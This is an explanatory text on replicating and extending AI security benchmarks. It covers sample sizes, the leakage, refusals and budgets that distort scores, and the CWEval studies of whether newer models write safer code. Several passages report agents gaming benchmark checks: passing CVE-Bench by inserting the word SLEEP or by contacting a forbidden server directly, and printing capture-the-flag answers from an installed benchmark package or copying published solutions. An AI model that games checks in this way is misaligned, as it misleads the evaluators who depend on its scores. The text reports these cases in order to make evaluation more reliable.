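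A replicator can still check whether the two effects go in the same direction, and can decide in advance how small an improvement on the quiz would count against the claim. The scoping review also describes Bayesian evidence synthesis, which combines the evidence for a shared claim instead of the effects. Each study gets a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely its data are if the claim is true than if it is false. If the click study has a Bayes factor of 6 and the quiz study has one of 0.5, the combined evidence favours the claim by 6 × 0.5 = 3 to 1. This doesn't show that the two effects are equally large, and its value depends on how well the quiz tests the claim.

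### How large a replication has to be

Replicators often choose a sample size that would detect an effect as large as the original one. Simonsohn calls this misleading, because journals prefer significant results, and small studies reach significance mostly when they overestimate the effect. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and each group has 20 people, the estimates that reach significance will average 0.78. If original studies had a 50% chance of detecting their effects, replications planned this way to have an 80% chance would have about a 51% chance.

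His alternative is to recruit 2.5 times as many people as the original study did. If there is no effect at all, the small-telescopes test then has about an 80% chance of showing that the effect is too small for the original study to have detected. The phishing replication would need 500 people per group instead of 200. *The 90x75x50 heuristic* (Simonsohn, 2016) adds that 3.5 times the original sample raises the chance to nearly 90%.

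The rule suits small original studies. A replication of the hospital phishing trial, which had 19,500 employees, would need almost 49,000 under this rule. For a trial that large, planning for the smallest effect that would change somebody's decision is more sensible. If a hospital would buy a lesson only when it cut clicks from 30% to 25%, a trial would need about 1,250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

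When results are clustered, collecting more from each cluster soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 suggestions from each of 29 Copilot scenarios are worth about 87 independent ones. A thousand from each would be worth only 96. The replicator needs more scenarios, and she can calculate how many from the spread of the changes between the two studies, which had a standard deviation of 38 points. For an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 9 points:

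scenarios needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 38² / 9² ≈ 140

That is almost five times as many as Majdinasab and colleagues used, but each could have far fewer suggestions. Likewise, a general claim about fuzzers needs more programs rather than more runs on one program.

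## Extending a benchmark to separate progress from measurement artefacts

Adding tasks to a benchmark makes its scores more precise, but precision doesn't explain why a score has risen. In CVE-Bench, an AI agent tries to break into web applications that contain real, publicly listed vulnerabilities. *CyberEvolver* (2026) collects published CVE-Bench results. The best agents succeeded on at most 12.5% of the benchmark's 40 tasks in March 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% in February 2026.

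The 2026 test used a different model and only 34 of the 40 tasks. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six omitted tasks, it would still have scored about 77%, so the choice of tasks explains little of the rise. But both tests used the first version of the benchmark, whose oracle had faults that later versions repaired. A more capable agent may find more of these faults to exploit, and the two scores don't show how much this contributed to the rise.

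A higher score can have several causes besides greater ability:

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model saw the tasks in training | Add tasks published after its training ended |
| The agent looked up the answers | Run it without internet access |
| A better agent program around the model | Run the old and new models in the same program |
| More attempts, time or money | Give every system the same limits |
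| A faulty oracle | Score the same outputs with the old oracle and a repaired one |
| Fewer refusals | Count refusals separately from failures |
| Chance | Use more tasks and repeat the runs |

A benchmark extension is a new version that changes one of these things and holds the rest fixed. If the new system keeps its lead in every extension, the best remaining explanation is that it is more capable.

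### Keeping the old tasks

An extended benchmark needs a set of unchanged tasks that both the old and new systems attempt. The old systems' published scores are often not enough, because they may come from different tasks.

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises where the solver proves success by submitting a secret string called a flag. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported that their agent solved 95% of the tasks, compared with 72% for an earlier agent called EnIGMA. But they had dropped 15 tasks, 12 of them because the required internet resources were unavailable, so the 95% is 81 out of 85, while the 72% is out of all 100. If EnIGMA solved none of the 15 dropped tasks, it scored 85% on the rest, and the new agent's lead was 11 points instead of 23.

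The extension should still drop broken tasks, since nobody can solve them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 web browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, making one leading agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low. Broken tasks should be dropped for every system and the old scores recalculated, which is easy if the original results were published for each task.

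### The same model in a better program

A language model needs an agent program to run the commands it writes, return the output and determine when to stop. Turtayev and colleagues' best evidence comes from their own experiments, in which they changed this program but kept the same 85 tasks.

The original program allowed ten commands per attempt and showed the model only its last five commands, with at most 500 characters of output from each. GPT-4o solved 43 tasks using this program, with ten attempts at each. The new program showed the model its full history, offered more hacking tools, allowed up to 30 turns and made the model write down its reasoning before each command. With GPT-4o as the only model, the new program solved 79 tasks, with five attempts at each.

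The gain of 36 tasks can't come from a newer model, easier tasks or more attempts. The extra turns probably explain little of it. The best version of the agent, which used another model, o1-preview, for planning, solved 81 tasks, and it solved only four fewer when cut back to ten turns. With the much smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, it still solved 71, far more than GPT-4o had solved in the old program.

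Leakage is harder to exclude. The researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right, though seven of those tasks seemed easy. Another agent sometimes submitted the flag of a different task, which suggests it had seen some of the flags in training. GPT-4o's training was the same in both programs, so leakage alone doesn't explain the gain, but the new program may have helped it use what it remembered.

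When a paper introduces a new model and a new program together, running the old model in the new program separates their effects.

### Attempts, budgets and refusals

Extra attempts can raise a score without any change to the model or the program. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 InterCode-CTF tasks with one attempt per task and 53 with ten.

The amount spent on each task has a similar effect. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested agents on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking tasks from professional competitions. They then rescored the finished runs, counting a task as solved only if the run had cost no more than $0.80. The agents had no information about their budget, so this should give about the same result as stopping them at $0.80.

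| Model | Solved for up to $0.80 | Solved with the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 36 points with the lower budget and by 20 with the full budget. Neither gap is the single correct one, so it is better to report scores at several budgets.

No standard correction can replace these runs, because models gain such different amounts from extra resources. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger budget. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of general agent tasks, changing the reasoning setting from low to high raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.3% to 55.9%, but GPT-5.4's only from 57.8% to 60.2%.

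Refusals can distort a comparison even more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench in Kassianik and colleagues' first test because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. After OpenAI verified their account for security work, the model scored 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues warn that other things may have changed between the two tests, and the same model's score on a defensive benchmark fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Still, the rise on Cybench is not good evidence that the model got better at hacking, because a low score caused by refusals is a poor measure of what the model could do for someone who got past them.

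### Repairing the oracle

Zhu and colleagues found two serious faults in CVE-Bench's oracle. The first was in its check for time-based SQL injection, an attack that makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, so that the attacker can work out secret data from the delays. The oracle checked whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This inflated performance by 32.5 points.

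The second fault was in the oracle for attacks that make a web application contact a forbidden server. The oracle checked only whether something had contacted the server, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly. The researchers became suspicious because agents passed every time in trial runs. Blocking the direct route lowered the success rate by 10 points. The repair changed only the check, so those points had not reflected skill at attacking applications.

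Repairs like these make new scores hard to compare with old ones. The 32.5-point correction can't simply be subtracted from earlier results, because the original CVE-Bench paper's best result was only 12.5%. The correction must come from different runs or from a subset of the tasks. According to *CyberEvolver*, version 2.0 of the benchmark included the repairs, and version 2.1 stopped counting the upload of a forbidden file as a success and required the agent to run its own code on the server instead. Results from the three versions therefore belong in separate columns.

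Researchers can connect the columns by scoring the same outputs with both oracles. The clearest example comes from *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SEC-bench, the 2025 benchmark that asks agents to reproduce real vulnerabilities. SEC-bench gives the agent a crash report, which can name the vulnerable function. Lee, Liu and colleagues considered this more help than a real bug hunter would get. They built 344 new tasks from vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. Each task names the source files to examine and the type of flaw to look for, and the agent must write a program that triggers the flaw.

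The tasks, the information and the oracle all differ from SEC-bench's, so a lower score on SEC-bench Pro wouldn't show which of them made it harder. But Lee, Liu and colleagues also graded the same runs in three ways. The simplest grader accepts any crash. A stricter one, similar to those in several popular benchmarks, requires a crash before the official patch and a clean run after it. The third runs the attack on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the software, then asks a language model whether the evidence points to the intended flaw. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand and corrected 17 of the graded runs. Adding up the three pieces of software gives these totals:

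| Tasks solved, out of 344 | Any crash | Crash before the patch only | Judge, corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 160 | 80 | 134 |
| GPT-5.5 | 242 | 110 | 201 |
| Gain | 82 | 30 | 67 |

The newer model's gain is 24, 9 or 19 percentage points, depending on the grader. The simplest grader counts crashes from unrelated bugs as successes. The strict one rejected 204 of the 464 correct solutions across all six models tested, for example because the patched software still crashed on a related bug. The strongest models lost the most.

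Both models ran in OpenAI's Codex program with a limit of 90 minutes per task, so the tasks, the program and the time limit don't explain the gain. GPT-5.5 also scored higher under all three oracles. Leakage remains possible, since the vulnerabilities and their patches are public and the newer model's training data may include more of them.

An equal time limit may also favour faster systems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31% of the tasks and ran out of time on 60%. Among the tasks that each model finished, Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.5 on all three pieces of software. But the tasks a model finishes in time are probably the easier ones, so only a test with a longer limit could show whether Opus 4.6 would catch up.

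SEC-bench Pro also shows how hard it is to change one thing at a time. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in an earlier test with internet access, where some agents downloaded the official patch or the original attack. It solved 106 in the final test, which had no internet access. But the final test also required many of the attacks to work from an ordinary user's account, while the earlier one ran them all with full administrator rights. Lee, Liu and colleagues point out that the drop of 16 tasks therefore doesn't measure the effect of internet access.

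Even the simple oracle of a capture-the-flag task can mislead, because it accepts a correct flag however the agent got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models on four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the flags came with evidence of a real attack. Requiring that evidence lowered every model's score and changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings (1 would mean the same order).

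This stricter rule has its own bias. Human reviewers found 115 flags that a model had worked out in its reasoning without running an attack. That may be a valid way to solve an encryption puzzle, but the rule counts it as a failure. A repaired oracle needs testing on known successes and failures, just as the old one did.

### How much of a gain carries over to fresh tasks

The tests so far can't detect a model that has learned the old tasks, or their answers, from its training data. For that, the extension needs fresh tasks. In an invented example, an old and a new model attempt both sets under the same conditions:

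| | Old tasks | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 38% |
| New model | 75% | 60% |
| Gain | 35 points | 22 points |

The gain that doesn't carry over is 35 − 22 = 13 points. The same number comes from comparing the drops between the two sets, which are 15 points for the new model and 2 for the old one:

(75 − 60) − (40 − 38) = 13

The old model also did slightly worse on the fresh tasks, perhaps because they are harder. The calculation removes that difference, so the estimated effect of leakage is smaller than the new model's full 15-point drop.

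It depends on three assumptions. The fresh tasks must be new to both models, so they have to date from after the newer model's training ended. The agent program, limits and oracle must be the same in all four cells, which usually means running the old model again. Any difference in difficulty between the two task sets must affect both models equally. If the fresh set contains more tasks of a kind that the new model did not improve on, part of the 13 points reflects that mix of tasks and not leakage.

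The old model may also have seen some of the old tasks. In that case its 40% is inflated, and the 13 points measure only how much more the new model benefited from having seen them. If the two sets are equally difficult, the new model's inflation is the full 15 points.

Random error is larger here than in a simple comparison because the calculation combines four uncertain scores. If the scores are independent and each set has 100 tasks, the 95% interval is 13 ± 19 points. Each set would need about 200 tasks for the interval to exclude zero.

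Subtracting percentage points can also mislead when one set is much harder. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared models on old capture-the-flag tasks and in live competitions. GPT-4.1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 16.9% to 11.4% on the old tasks and by 7.1% to 5.1% in the live ones, so its lead shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.0. But it solved about 1.5 times as many old tasks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.4 times as many live ones, so most of its relative lead remained. In the invented example, the gain shrinks by either measure, with the new model's score falling from 1.9 times the old model's to 1.6 times.

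Even if all the assumptions hold, the 13 points may not be due to memorisation, because developers may have tuned the new model to the style of the old tasks without training it on them. The 22 points that carry over are evidence of progress on this kind of task, but not of better security skills in general.

### ImageNetV2 and GSM1k

Two well-known studies from outside security show how the comparison can come out. ImageNet is a test of image recognition on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new test images, now known as ImageNetV2. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on them. The researchers divided such a drop into three parts:

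drop = effect of tuning to the old images + difference between the two sets + chance

Chance could explain little of the drop in scores, since with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point at most. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones, which is evidence against the popular explanation that researchers had tuned their designs by checking them against the same images for years. If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because they had more opportunity for it.

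All the progress made on the old images carried over to the new ones, even though every score dropped. AlexNet, an early model, scored 56.5% on the old images and 44.0% on the new ones, while the best model scored 82.9% and 72.2%. The gain was therefore 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

They had tried to prevent this by measuring how many paid workers agreed with each image's label and choosing new images whose agreement rates matched those of the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found why this failed. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so an unclear image could get a high agreement rate by chance. The pool of new candidates contained more unclear images than ImageNet did, so more of the images chosen for the new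 set had high rates by chance.

When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. The original measurements had put the new images slightly ahead. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

A security team could easily make the same mistake by timing a few students on a large pool of hacking tasks and keeping those that took as long as the old tasks. Some of these would match only by luck, so the team should time different students on the chosen tasks before relying on the match.

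GSM8k is a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. To check that the two sets were similarly difficult, they gave 14 people 15 minutes on each, and these people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication, and so couldn't have trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets. Such models are ideal for the "old model" row of the calculation.

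Some of the newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The new problems were no harder for people or for the two older models, so difficulty couldn't explain the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the strongest models of 2024 scored almost as well on the new problems, so memorisation didn't explain their high scores. Even Phi-2, a small model whose score dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

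### Fresh tasks in security

Realistic hacking tasks take longer to write than arithmetic problems, so researchers have looked for tasks that other people are already producing. Lee, Bae and Yun entered AI agents in five live capture-the-flag competitions in 2025, before anyone had published solutions. Averaged over three models and two agent programs, the agents solved 6.3% of the live tasks and 14.4% of 180 tasks from competitions held between 2017 and 2023.

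This looks like strong evidence of leakage, but the difference may also arise because one set of tasks was harder. A public rating of the competitions suggests the two sets were broadly comparable, though it rates whole competitions, not individual tasks. The study included no model too old to have seen the 2017–2023 tasks, and Lee, Bae and Yun say they can't separate the two causes.

The evidence that agents look up answers is clearer. One agent program's score on the old tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1% when it had a web search tool. The logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a published solution. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and printed the flag. Live tasks prevent this without taking away the search tool, which human competitors also use.

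Newly disclosed vulnerabilities are another source of fresh tasks. In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) show a model the same function before and after a security fix and ask it to choose one. Software can collect these pairs from public records, so the benchmark can grow as people report new flaws. But the published scores, for 14 models, come from an existing public dataset, so they don't show how the models do on fresh tasks.

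Once new tasks are published, models may be trained on them too. Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if the leading open models scored 95% on it. Keeping the tasks private protects against this but prevents outsiders from checking them, so a promised release date is a reasonable compromise.

### When there are no fresh tasks

Rewriting the old tasks takes less work. Zhang, Da and colleagues describe earlier work that turned maths problems into templates and filled in new numbers for each test. In a hacking task, a researcher could replace the flag, rename the functions and move the flaw to another file. These changes stop a model from passing by repeating a memorised flag, but it could still reuse a memorised attack method.

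Rewriting can also change the difficulty by accident. The name "copy_without_check" reveals the function's flaw, so renaming it "f1" removes a hint. Running an older model on both versions is a useful check here too, as is having people solve them.

The earlier test for shortcuts, removing the evidence, is even simpler and can also reveal memorised answers. Kassianik and colleagues did this with BOTS v1, a public set of questions about computer logs from simulated attacks. Given only the questions, with no logs or other tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. With the logs and tools, they earned 81.0% and 88.4%. Some answers may be easy to guess, but that would have helped both models. Memorisation is unlikely to explain Fable 5's lead, since it scored far lower than GPT-5.5 when given only the questions.

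## How one benchmark extension changed a finding about AI-written code

In 2026 two teams used the same benchmark to ask whether newer language models write safer code, and they reached different conclusions. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues tested 12 models and found some progress in proprietary models but none in Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues kept the tasks and scoring but tested 32 models, nearly all of which the first team had not tested. They found no split between open-weight and proprietary models.

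### Running the code instead of scanning it

Both teams used CWEval, a benchmark that Peng, Cui and colleagues introduced in *CWEVAL* (2025). It has 119 small programming tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. The model gets the start of a function and a description of what it should do, with no mention of security, and writes the rest. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs attacks against it.

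Many earlier benchmarks used a static oracle, a scanner that reads the code without running it, and such scanners can miss many weaknesses. Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, had GitHub Copilot complete 130 Python prompts, each written to elicit a particular weakness. The scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 24 completions (18.46%), while manual inspection found it in 96 (73.84%). Part of this difference may come from labelling, because an alarm counted only if its CWE number matched the prompt's.

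Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) got a similar result on a small sample in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. CodeQL detected two of the 21 programs that they had manually judged vulnerable. A language model acting as the judge flagged all 21, but it also flagged all 21 safe programs.

These errors can skew a comparison because they depend on how the code is written. Peng and colleagues give the example of a function that checks a web address before sending the user there. One CodeQL rule looks for a few risky ways of comparing text. It caught two insecure versions of the function, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. A new model with a different coding style could therefore get a better score without writing safer code.

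CWEval's dynamic oracle runs the program and checks its behavior. For a function that an attacker might stall, the test sets a time limit. For C code that might read outside its allotted memory, the test uses a tool that reports such reads as they occur. Peng and colleagues also wrote one secure solution to each task and at least one that works but is insecure, then confirmed that the tests distinguished between them.

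Running the code also misses some problems, because the security tests use a limited number of attacks and a program that withstands them may still be vulnerable to another. Cannavale and colleagues therefore call their measured gap between working code and secure code a lower bound. But the measured gap could also be too large, because the functional tests are incomplete too and some programs that pass them may not work. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares static analysis with other kinds of check, found that they detect largely different problems, so no single kind is enough.

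### Two scores and the gap between them

CWEval tests whether each program works and whether it is secure, because a model can avoid every vulnerability by writing nothing useful. Dai and colleagues found 63 cases in which PromSec, a method for making generated code safer, had turned working but insecure code into "secure" code that no longer worked. In 58 of them, PromSec had removed the risky part.

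Suppose a model writes n programs for a task, of which p work and b are both working and secure. If somebody draws k of the n programs at random, the chance that at least one works is

1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance that all k programs fail. The average of this result over all tasks is func@k. Replacing p with b gives func-sec@k, the chance of getting at least one program that works and is secure. The functionality-security gap is the difference:

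gap(k) = func@k − func-sec@k

In an invented task, a model writes 10 programs, of which 8 work and 2 of those are also secure. The func@5 score is 1, because only two programs fail and any five must include at least one that works. The func-sec@5 score, which is the probability that five programs picked at random include at least one that both works and is secure, is 1 − C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78.

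| Attempts (k) | func@k | func-sec@k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For the same ten programs, the gap is either 0.60 or zero, depending on k. The single-attempt figure is more relevant for a programmer who accepts the first answer. The figures for larger k describe what a model can do if somebody can pick out the secure program afterwards.

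The gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are both working and secure can narrow even when both shares fall, so a narrower gap isn't always an improvement. Peng and colleagues tested a version of the model CodeLlama that other researchers had trained to write safer code. Its single-attempt gap was 8 points, compared with 17 for the original model. But 15% of its programs worked, down from 31%, and 7% were both working and secure, down from 14%.

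### The first study

Cannavale and colleagues tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and had each model write 10 programs per task. With ten attempts, functional scores levelled off above 90% in all three families. The gap was still 10 points for the newest GPT, 17.7 for the newest Claude Sonnet and 25.2 for the newest Llama.

With ten programs and ten attempts, each task can score only 0 or 1, so these figures are noisy. A task that a model solves securely 10% of the time will score 1 in about 65% of repeated experiments and 0 in the rest.

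They estimated by regression that the gap narrowed by 21.6 points between the first and last GPT versions, by 12.9 points for Claude, and by 1.9 points for Llama. The Llama change could easily be chance (p = 0.43). They concluded that proprietary models had improved only marginally and that open-weight models were stagnating.

The word "marginally" understates the earlier study's results. It is based on a coefficient of about −0.05, which is roughly the change from the first version of GPT or Claude to the second. Santos de Moura and colleagues quote figures from the study showing that GPT's single-attempt gap fell by 60% over all four versions, from 0.360 to 0.144. Since functional scores had levelled off, "safer, but not much smarter" would describe GPT better than the paper's title does.

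The study's title fits the results for Llama, but Llama had less time to improve. According to the dates in the study, the four Llama versions span nine months and end in January 2025, while the GPT versions span 20 months and end in December 2025. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of open weights with the effect of the models' age.

### The same tasks with 32 models

Santos de Moura and colleagues chose two proprietary model families, from OpenAI and Google, and five open-weight ones: Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax. They took three successive flagship models from each family and the smaller, cheaper models that some of the companies offer. Each model wrote 100 programs per task instead of 10, and together they wrote 380,800.

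The larger number of samples made it possible to estimate scores for 50 attempts. The extra samples add less precision than they seem to, because there are still 119 tasks and programs for the same task resemble each other.

To test whether a family had improved, the researchers calculated the gap for each flagship model on each task. They then fitted a regression with the model's stage (first, middle or newest) as the only predictor. A coefficient of −0.175 for the newest stage means that the newest model's average gap across the tasks is 17.5 points narrower than the first model's.

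The three gaps for one task are related, because a task that is hard to solve securely tends to be hard for every model. Treating them as independent would be the same mistake as treating repeated Copilot suggestions for one scenario as independent. The regression therefore groups the results by task, so a family's improvement counts as significant only if it is large compared with the variation between tasks, however many programs the models wrote.

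| | Cannavale and colleagues | Santos de Moura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 from 3 families | 32 from 7 families |
| Programs per task and model | 10 | 100 |
| GPT's gap, first to newest model | 0.360 to 0.144 | 0.30 to 0.13 |
| Open-weight families that narrowed the gap significantly | 0 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Newest model in the family with no significant single-attempt change | Llama 4 Scout, 0.296 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.28 |

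The two studies agree closely on GPT. They disagree about what separates the families that improved from those that didn't. The next table gives the change in the gap from each family's first flagship to its newest:

| Family | One attempt | p | 50 attempts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.175 | <0.001 | −0.148 | <0.001 |
| Google | −0.027 | 0.486 | −0.107 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek | −0.094 | <0.001 | −0.160 | <0.001 |
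| MiniMax | −0.056 | 0.023 | −0.085 | 0.001 |
| Qwen | −0.050 | 0.006 | −0.033 | 0.167 |
| Z.ai | −0.046 | 0.024 | −0.077 | <0.001 |
| Moonshot | −0.037 | 0.015 | not significant | 0.753 |

Santos de Moura and colleagues report that every family narrowed its gap significantly for at least one of two numbers of attempts, so each family had two chances to pass. A strict correction for all 14 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0036, which only OpenAI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai meet. The claim that every family improved is therefore doubtful, but three of those four families are open-weight, so the results are still evidence against a simple split between open-weight and proprietary models.

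Whether Llama behaves differently from the other open-weight families is less clear. Llama's change of −0.019, with a p-value of 0.43, implies a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.03. The single-attempt changes for MiniMax, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot all fall inside that interval, and only DeepSeek's is clearly larger. The first study found no significant change in Llama, but that doesn't show that Llama had stagnated.

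Gemini's code also improved, although its gap narrowed by less than 3 points. The share of its programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were both working and secure rose from 38% to about 66%. Among programs that worked, the insecure share fell from 45% to about 30%, so a company choosing code that already passes its functional tests would get insecure code less often.

Comparing three stages also reveals changes that a before-and-after comparison would miss. With 50 attempts, the gap widened significantly at the middle stage for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, then narrowed. The smaller models were usually not significantly worse than the flagships. In the nine comparisons where the difference was significant, the smaller model had the wider gap in eight. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose single-attempt gap was narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

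### Other explanations for the different result

The extension also changed the models and raised CWEval's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so many would have reached that limit before finishing any code. Santos de Moura and colleagues allowed 65,536 tokens, or 32,768 for two Qwen models that can't handle as much text. An unfinished program fails both tests, so keeping the old limit could have made the gap look smaller than it is.

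The higher limit makes the test fairer, but it also lets newer models do more work per answer. OpenAI's and Google's first models didn't reason and their newest ones do, so their improvement reflects both better models and extra reasoning. Cannavale and colleagues avoided this problem by turning reasoning off in GPT-5.2. It doesn't affect the main finding about open-weight models, because in each of the five families the first and newest flagships either both reason or both don't.

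Four of the oldest proprietary models are in the study only because Peng and colleagues had saved their results. Google no longer offers Gemini 1.5, so nobody can generate that model's programs again through Google's service. Santos de Moura and colleagues made three small fixes to the tests. If each fix affected one task, together they would change the average gap by at most 3/119, or 2.5 percentage points, which is far too little to explain OpenAI's improvement.

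GPT-4o is the only model that appears in both studies, so it is the best check on whether they measure the same thing. Combining the first study's starting gap with its regression coefficient gives GPT-4o a single-attempt gap of 0.360 − 0.047 = 0.313. The second study's figure is 0.30, which is reassuringly close, though the studies used different versions of the model. Cannavale and colleagues used a November 2024 snapshot, and Peng and colleagues used one from August 2024. The second study's table dates GPT-4o to May 2024, which seems to be the model's release date rather than the date of the version Peng and colleagues tested.

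Testing Llama directly would have been more useful. Its weights are public, so Santos de Moura and colleagues could have run the old Llama models with 100 samples per task. They left out Llama and Claude because the first study had already covered them. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from Llama itself, how much from its age and how much from the smaller sample.

Contamination could also explain some of the improvement. CWEval's tasks, tests and secure solutions are on GitHub, where model developers may have collected them as training data. Both teams point out that this can't explain why models keep failing some tasks. It could explain why they improved on others, but neither team wrote new tasks to check. The earliest Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models in the study came out after CWEval, so both the first and newest models in those families could have been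 trained on it, though the newest may have been trained on more copies.

Another limitation is that the regression treats the 119 tasks as separate, although many are translations of one another into different programming languages. If a model's progress on a task is similar in all five languages, the true uncertainty is larger than reported. Results with p-values between 0.015 and 0.024 would be the first to lose significance.

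The benchmark may have only one or two tasks for a given type of weakness. Both studies found that the newest proprietary models had become worse at avoiding out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory. All the working programs that GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 wrote for the relevant tasks had this flaw, while none from the oldest versions did. But the second study reused the first study's tasks, so it doesn't show that the problem extends to other C code.

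The evidence is better for two weaknesses that persist in nearly every model family. In log injection, an attacker puts a line break in a message to forge an extra log entry. In header injection, the attacker similarly uses a line break to add a header to a web response. In both studies, models almost always copied the attacker's text without removing the line breaks. These failures appear across languages and in nine independently developed families, so they are unlikely to be specific to one task or company.

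### The study's place in the Tree of Validity

In Olszewski and colleagues' scheme, the domain is different because Santos de Moura and colleagues studied other models, and did so later. The method is nearly the same, since they kept the prompts, tests and temperature (the randomness setting) wherever they could. The data are new, except for the saved results for four models. The analysis uses the same scores and a closely related regression.

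A stricter reader could classify the study differently. Mack and colleagues count any change, so the new token limit would make the method different. The analysis would also count as different. Santos de Moura and colleagues say they follow the first study's regression method, but Cannavale and colleagues describe a mixed model, which handles repeated tasks in another way by giving each task its own baseline.

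If the original claim was about open-weight models in general, the study is still close to an exact replication, because it tests more model families from that population. Cannavale and colleagues had warned that their results might not apply to families such as DeepSeek. The new study shows that one family was too few to support a claim about open-weight models, but it doesn't expose a mistake in their measurements.

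The next replicator may find the first study easier to work with because its data and scripts were posted online. Santos de Moura and colleagues list a replication package among their contributions, but they write in their data statement that the data are available on reasonable request.

### Wider gaps on larger tasks

Each CWEval task covers a single function, and models do worse on benchmarks with larger tasks. In SusVibes, coding agents work in real open-source projects, on tasks based on those projects' past vulnerabilities. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhao reports that the agent with the best functional score solved 57% of the tasks, but its solutions were both working and secure for only 11.8% of all tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) presents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, ranging from single functions to whole source trees. The best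 of six leading models wrote working and secure code for 25% of the tasks.

A widely reported industry study gives similar numbers. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes tests of four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks from SusVibes and an older benchmark, CyberSecEval. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time. According to the article, 24% to 36% of all answers were both working and secure.

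The primary source is *The Weather Report*, a study that Checkmarx initiated and paid for. An outside research firm, The Weather Report Inc., carried it out and, according to Checkmarx, had full control over the design and conclusions. Checkmarx sells tools for finding flaws in software, so it benefits from the finding that AI-written code needs security checks, but academic studies of similar tasks have found equally poor results.

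The company's summary and the article differ on what the percentages mean. Checkmarx says 24% to 36% of the *working* code was secure, which would be about 20% to 34% of all answers. Lagonsin also writes that two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers contained the targeted weakness, which fits Checkmarx's version better. The gap is around 50 to 70 points either way.

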